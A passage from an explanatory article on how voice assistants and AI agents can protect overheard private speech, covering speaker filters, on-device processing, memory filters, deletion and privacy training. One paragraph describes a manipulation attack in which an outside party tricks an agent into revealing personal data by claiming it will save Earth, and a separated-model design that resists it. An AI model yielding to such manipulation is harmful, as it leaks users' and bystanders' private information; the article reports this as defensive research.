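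However, someone has to press the mute button before the private conversation starts. The Portland couple had no reason to mute their Echo before talking about hardwood floors. A muted speaker also can't detect its wake word, so its owner has to walk over and turn the microphone back on. Few of the owners Malkin and colleagues surveyed had ever muted or unplugged their speaker for privacy.

A second approach is to keep only the voices of people who have enrolled. The owner records a few sentences to create a voiceprint, and the device discards speech that doesn't match it closely enough. This requires analyzing bystanders' voices too. The intrusion is small if the device does the analysis itself and deletes the measurements at once, but greater if it sends bystanders' speech to a server.

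Speaker filters make the same two kinds of error as wake-word detectors. If Tom's pendant picks up 600 sentences from other people in an evening and wrongly accepts 3% of them, it keeps 18 sentences it should have dropped. Even a perfect filter would keep Tom's own speech, which can reveal other people's private information, as when he asks, "So you can't drink because of the new medication?"

Voice recognition can also conflict with other privacy settings. If Alexa users choose not to save any recordings, Amazon deletes the voice IDs on their account, so Alexa can no longer recognize them by voice. A speaker filter that relied on those IDs would stop working for the most cautious owners.

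### Processing on the device or in a sealed cloud

With on-device transcription, a phone or speaker turns speech into text without sending the audio anywhere. The company doesn't receive people's voices, but it still receives their words if the device sends the transcript to a cloud assistant. To keep the words private too, the device has to write the summary or answer the question itself.

Apple designed Private Cloud Compute, which it announced in 2024, for requests that are too demanding for a phone. Before sending a request, the phone checks that certain Apple servers are running software that Apple has listed in a public log, then encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it. Outside researchers can inspect the software. The servers are supposed to keep nothing after returning the answer, and Apple gives its own staff no way to look inside them. Google announced a similar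 system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025.

Users still have to trust the hardware. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (Lin, Wang and Zhang, 2026) points out that sealed computing depends on the integrity of the chips and on the remote check of the software. A program's pattern of memory use can also reveal something about the data.

A sealed server also protects information only during processing. Once the answer reaches Tom's phone, the assistant can save what medication Marcus takes to its memory or mention it in an email.

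### Amazon's change of March 2025

Until March 28, 2025, some Echo owners could stop their voice recordings from going to Amazon's cloud. Amazon withdrew that option, saying its new generative AI features needed the cloud's processing power. According to BGR's *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon*, Amazon switched those owners to a setting called "Don't save recordings", under which it receives the audio but deletes it after processing.

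Amazon told SecurityWeek that less than 0.03% of customers used the old option. The figure is low partly because the option worked on only three Echo models, in the United States and in English.

Scharon Harding, quoted in *Alexa Removing “Do Not Send Voice Recordings” Feature*, criticized the "privacy concessions" people would have to make to keep functions on devices they had already bought. The Conversation's *Everything you say to an Alexa speaker will be sent to Amazon* (2025) said that owners who chose not to save recordings would lose personalization features, and attributed the change partly to Amazon wanting to profit from Alexa.

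Amazon's reason explains why it needs the cloud, but a large language model there could have worked from text instead of audio. Under the old option, the Echo transcribed commands itself and sent Amazon the text, according to TWiT's *Amazon Quietly Ending Voice Recording Privacy Feature on Select Echo Devices*.

Amazon could still offer local transcription as a choice, even though its servers recognize speech more accurately than an Echo can and newer models use tone of voice, which a transcript loses. The change shows that Amazon didn't consider local transcription worth supporting, but it doesn't show that a capable assistant is incompatible with it.

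Models that run on phones have improved since then. Later in 2025, Apple let app developers use its on-device language model, which has about 3 billion parameters, and software that transcribes long conversations on the device. Google released Gemma 3n, an open model that accepts speech and can run in 2 to 3 gigabytes of memory. Models like these can transcribe a dinner conversation and pick out a date for the calendar without a server.

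However, small models are less reliable at deciding what to disclose. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) used people's judgments of agents' messages in invented scenarios to guide automated scoring. On 200 test scenarios, Qwen3-4B, which is small enough to run on a recent phone, leaked sensitive information in 63% of its responses, compared with 23% for GPT-5.5, which runs in the cloud.

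Local processing conflicts mainly with using the most capable agents. A designer can reduce this conflict by transcribing and filtering speech on the phone, then sending the cloud only what a difficult task requires.

### At storage

The simplest storage limit is to discard the audio once software has transcribed it. Amazon's "Don't save recordings" setting does this, but Amazon keeps the transcript for at least 30 days. Amazon's *Delete Alexa Voice Recordings and Transcripts Automatically* says keeping the transcript lets customers review their conversation history. Amazon also uses the transcripts to improve its services.

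Expiry dates limit how much a company holds at any one time. A speaker that records by mistake 1.5 times a day would leave about 45 accidental recordings on file under a 30-day limit and about 820 under an 18-month limit. The owner doesn't have to find the recordings for them to be deleted. But when a recording expires, any facts the assistant has extracted from it stay on file unless they expire too.

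A filter can instead reject sensitive facts before the assistant stores them. In *What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), 146 people described 179 occasions when they had told an AI assistant something and later wanted it to forget. The researchers sorted these into 15 categories, which include emotionally vulnerable experiences as well as the usual health and financial details. They built FENCE, a filter that lets users choose categories once and keeps any conversation in those categories out of the assistant's memory. The assistant can still use the information during the conversation.

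Temporary chats in ChatGPT and Gemini and incognito chats in Claude offer similar protection, but the user has to choose them before saying anything private. Fifteen people who tried FENCE found it more usable and trustworthy than deleting memories afterward. All of them had previously wanted an assistant to forget something, so other users might be less enthusiastic. The categories came from people describing their own disclosures, so a dinner guest might choose different ones.

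*HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter for a memory system called MilaMem. The filter was a language model that checked each incoming sentence against instructions such as "Do not retain the user's health information". Without the filter, MilaMem had no way to follow these instructions. With it, at most 15 of 96 prohibited facts got through, but the filter also discarded about 164 of the 1,056 facts it should have kept.

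The filter accepted or rejected whole entries, but Goel and colleagues suggest that future versions could remove one fact and keep the rest.

### What "delete" reaches

Suppose an Echo activates by mistake and records a woman saying, "I think Dad has started drinking again." She finds the recording in the Alexa app and deletes it. What happens next depends on how many copies Amazon has made, and in what form:

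| Copy | What her deletion does |
|---|---|
| Audio | Removes it from her voice history |
| Transcript | Removes it if she deletes that too; otherwise it can remain until the chat has been inactive for 30 days |
| Summary or extracted fact | Removes it only if Amazon's software has linked it to the recording |
| Search index | Removes the entry only if the software updates the index |
| Training set | Could keep the clip out of future training, but doesn't change a model that has already learned from it |

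She can check the first two copies in the app, but she can't tell from her voice history whether the others exist or have been deleted.

Her father has fewer options. On older versions of Alexa, anyone in the room could say, "Delete everything I said today," if the owner had turned on deletion by voice. Amazon's *Ask Alexa to Delete Your Voice History* says that spoken requests can't delete voice history with Alexa+. Deleting it now requires access to the owner's account, which a visitor doesn't have.

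Memory systems often fail to forget even when the request is clear. In tests by Goel and colleagues, a user told an assistant related facts over several sessions and then asked it to forget one. The researchers counted a success only if the assistant revealed the fact before the request but not after it. The memory system MilaMem succeeded in 47 of 100 cases and Letta in 19. The other three systems never succeeded, partly because the versions tested could not carry out a deletion request in ordinary language.

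Even when MilaMem succeeded, it hid the chosen memories from search but left them in a raw log of everything it had received. An assistant can therefore pass a test of forgetting while its operator still has a record of what was said. ChatGPT failed more visibly, as it still revealed some personal details 48 hours after Jarin and colleagues had deleted everything.

Lin and colleagues argue that the evidence for a deletion has to match what the company claims. If the company claims only that the assistant will stop using a fact, testers can check by asking the assistant questions. If it claims to have erased the fact, they also have to inspect the summaries and other records that came from it, and check that restoring a backup doesn't bring the fact back.

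If a company tracked which recording each summary, fact and index entry came from, it could delete them along with the recording. This wouldn't work for a trained model, which mixes what it learns from millions of examples, so the safest course is to keep overheard speech out of training. The FTC's order against Amazon applies a narrower version of this rule to children's data.

### At recall

Another type of filter leaves stored facts in place but controls which ones reach the agent. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024), the early template for this design, used two language models. The first read the user's task and personal data and selected the details appropriate to share. The second received only those details and talked to the outside party, such as a restaurant.

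The separation matters most when the outside party is dishonest. In one attack, the attacker told the agent that it had to reveal personal information to save Earth from an alien invasion. An ordinary Gemini Ultra agent protected 94% of private details without attacks of this kind, but only 45% with them. AirGapAgent still protected 97% because the model that selected the data never saw the attacker's message.

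The tests used invented profiles with labeled fields, such as "allergies", which are much easier to sort than dinner conversation. Another Gemini Ultra prompt produced the labels for what was appropriate to share. One questionable label allowed an agent to discuss vacation preferences with a job recruiter.

Later designs work with messier data. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MINIM*, put the filter on the user's own device, where it examines what is on the screen before a remote agent sees it. A small model scores each item for sensitivity and for how necessary it is to the task:

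- If the item is unnecessary, the filter removes it.
- If it is necessary and sensitive, the filter replaces the private part with a placeholder.
- If it is necessary and not sensitive, the filter leaves it alone.

If Tom asks for help with an email while a login code is on his screen, the remote agent never receives the code. Yu and colleagues report much less leakage in tests based on shopping, Reddit and Gmail pages. When a task needs the private value, software on the device would have to fill it in.

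Goel and colleagues tested a filter on long-term memory. A language model checked each memory that MilaMem retrieved and passed on sensitive ones only if the task clearly needed them. The share of answers that were both helpful and free of leaks rose from 31% to 46%. This was the best result of any system tested, but more than half of the answers were still unhelpful, leaked sensitive information, or both.

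A filter can make an assistant more useful. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) reports small gains on general memory tests in most settings, because its filter also removed memories that shared words with the request but were irrelevant to it. Those tests measure how well an assistant answers questions from memory, so they don't show what happens when a filter withholds a sensitive fact that the task requires.

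Other designs let the agent keep private facts but guide how it shares them. PrivacyChecker, described in Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI*, has the agent list who would send each piece of information to whom and decide whether each transfer is appropriate before it acts. It cut GPT-4o's leaks on the *PrivacyLens* benchmark from 33% to 8%. With OpenAI's o3 on live tasks that involved three tools, leaks fell less, from 29% to 17%. In *Contextualized Privacy Defense for LLM Agents* (2026), a small second model advises the agent at each step. With either design, the agent can still reveal private facts by mistake.

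### Training models to withhold

Developers can also train a model to recognize what is appropriate to share. The best-known attempt is Lan et al. (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*. The method, called CI-RL, is based on Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. The model reasons about which facts suit the situation, writes its message, and receives a score:

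reward = (required facts included ÷ all required facts) − (restricted facts included ÷ all restricted facts)

Suppose Tom's calendar entry requires four facts, and Marcus's medication and the sister's rent are restricted. An entry with all four required facts and the medication scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A perfect entry scores 1, and an empty one scores 0, so the model can't earn a high score by leaving the entry empty.

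GPT-4 generated the 729 examples that the researchers used for training and testing. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (Lan, 2026) reports that the share of messages with every required fact and no restricted ones rose from 30% to 48% for one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and from 24% to 73% for a Mistral model. On *PrivacyLens*, which the models hadn't trained on, leaks fell by 17 to 19 percentage points for three of the four models that Microsoft lists. The fourth, a Llama model, did not improve.

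The reward searches for keywords, so a message that reveals the medication in other words could escape the penalty. Tamber and colleagues trained three newer models with CI-RL and found that the training reduced leaks largely by making the models withhold information the task needed.

For their alternative, they collected 3,516 assessments from 599 people, who marked what each message leaked or left out and explained why. During training, a language model used the assessments for each scenario to compare answers from the model being trained. All three models wrote more messages with neither leaks nor omissions after this training than after CI-RL. The best of the three still did so only 33% of the time, compared with 63% for GPT-5.5, which the researchers had not trained.

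*It Takes Two* (2026) addresses the same trade-off by training a model with two versions of itself as teachers. One is given reasons to include the necessary facts, and the other is given reasons to withhold the rest. The model learns to write what both would accept, and it outperformed CI-RL in the researchers' tests.

With overheard speech, the model may also not know enough about the situation. *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts* (Yi et al., 2025) found that supplying missing context improved models' privacy decisions, raising recall by up to 22.3%. A pendant may record Marcus mentioning his medication but miss his request that everyone keep it quiet. Training can't supply that missing request, but the assistant could ask Tom before sharing anything.

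### Software rules and the model's judgment

A rule enforced by software works even if the agent misunderstands the situation or is manipulated, since an agent can't reveal a fact it never received. Goel and colleagues add that one person may let several agents use the same memory. If each agent makes its own decisions, the least careful one determines how safe the information is.

The case for judgment is that fixed rules can't anticipate every situation. A ban on sharing health information would stop an assistant from telling a restaurant about a nut allergy.

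Most of the filters in these experiments combine the two approaches. Software prevents the agent from seeing the excluded facts, but another language model chooses which facts to exclude. The table shows what each method cost in usefulness:

| Method | Who decides | Privacy | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AirGapAgent, with Gemini Ultra | Separate model | Private details protected: 94% to 97% | Appropriate details shared: 99% to 89% |
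| Storage filter on MilaMem | Separate model | Prohibited facts recalled: up to 100% to at most 16% | Permitted facts recalled: 100% to 84% |
| Recall filter on MilaMem | Separate model | Tasks with a leak: 58% to 32% | Helpful answers: 75% to 70% |
| Privacy instructions for GPT-5.5 | The agent | Responses with a leak: 23% to 15% | Responses missing needed facts: 18% to 18% |
| Privacy instructions for Claude Opus 4.7 | The agent | Responses with a leak: 34% to 23% | Responses missing needed facts: 11% to 17% |
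| CI-RL training of Qwen3-8B | The agent | Responses with a leak: 75% to 43% | Responses missing needed facts: 41% to 54% |
| Training Qwen3-8B on human judgments | The agent | Responses with a leak: 75% to 41% | Responses missing needed facts: 41% to 49% |

The experiments used different tasks and scores, so the table can't show which method is best overall. AirGapAgent loses 10 points of usefulness and gains only 3 of privacy in these figures, which come from conversations with an honest outside party. Its advantage appears when someone tries to trick the agent.

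Instructing GPT-5.5 to protect privacy made it more careful, with no measurable downside. This conflicts with an earlier finding by Mireshghallah and colleagues that models given such instructions tend to share everything or nothing, according to their abstract as reproduced in Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026). Newer models may apply the instructions more selectively, or the difference may come from the tests. GPT-5.5 still leaked in about one response in seven.

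Older research on databases offers a stricter rule. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) describes information-flow control, in which each piece of data carries a label that passes to anything made from it. If the pendant's software labeled Marcus's remark "guest, do not share", a summary of the dinner would inherit the label, and the email program would block it. The label wouldn't depend on the agent's discretion, but the software would have to recognize Marcus's voice or ask Tom who was speaking. Labels also accumulate, so if one remark from Marcus restricts the whole summary, Tom can't send anyone the time of Leila's birthday dinner until he removes the label by hand.
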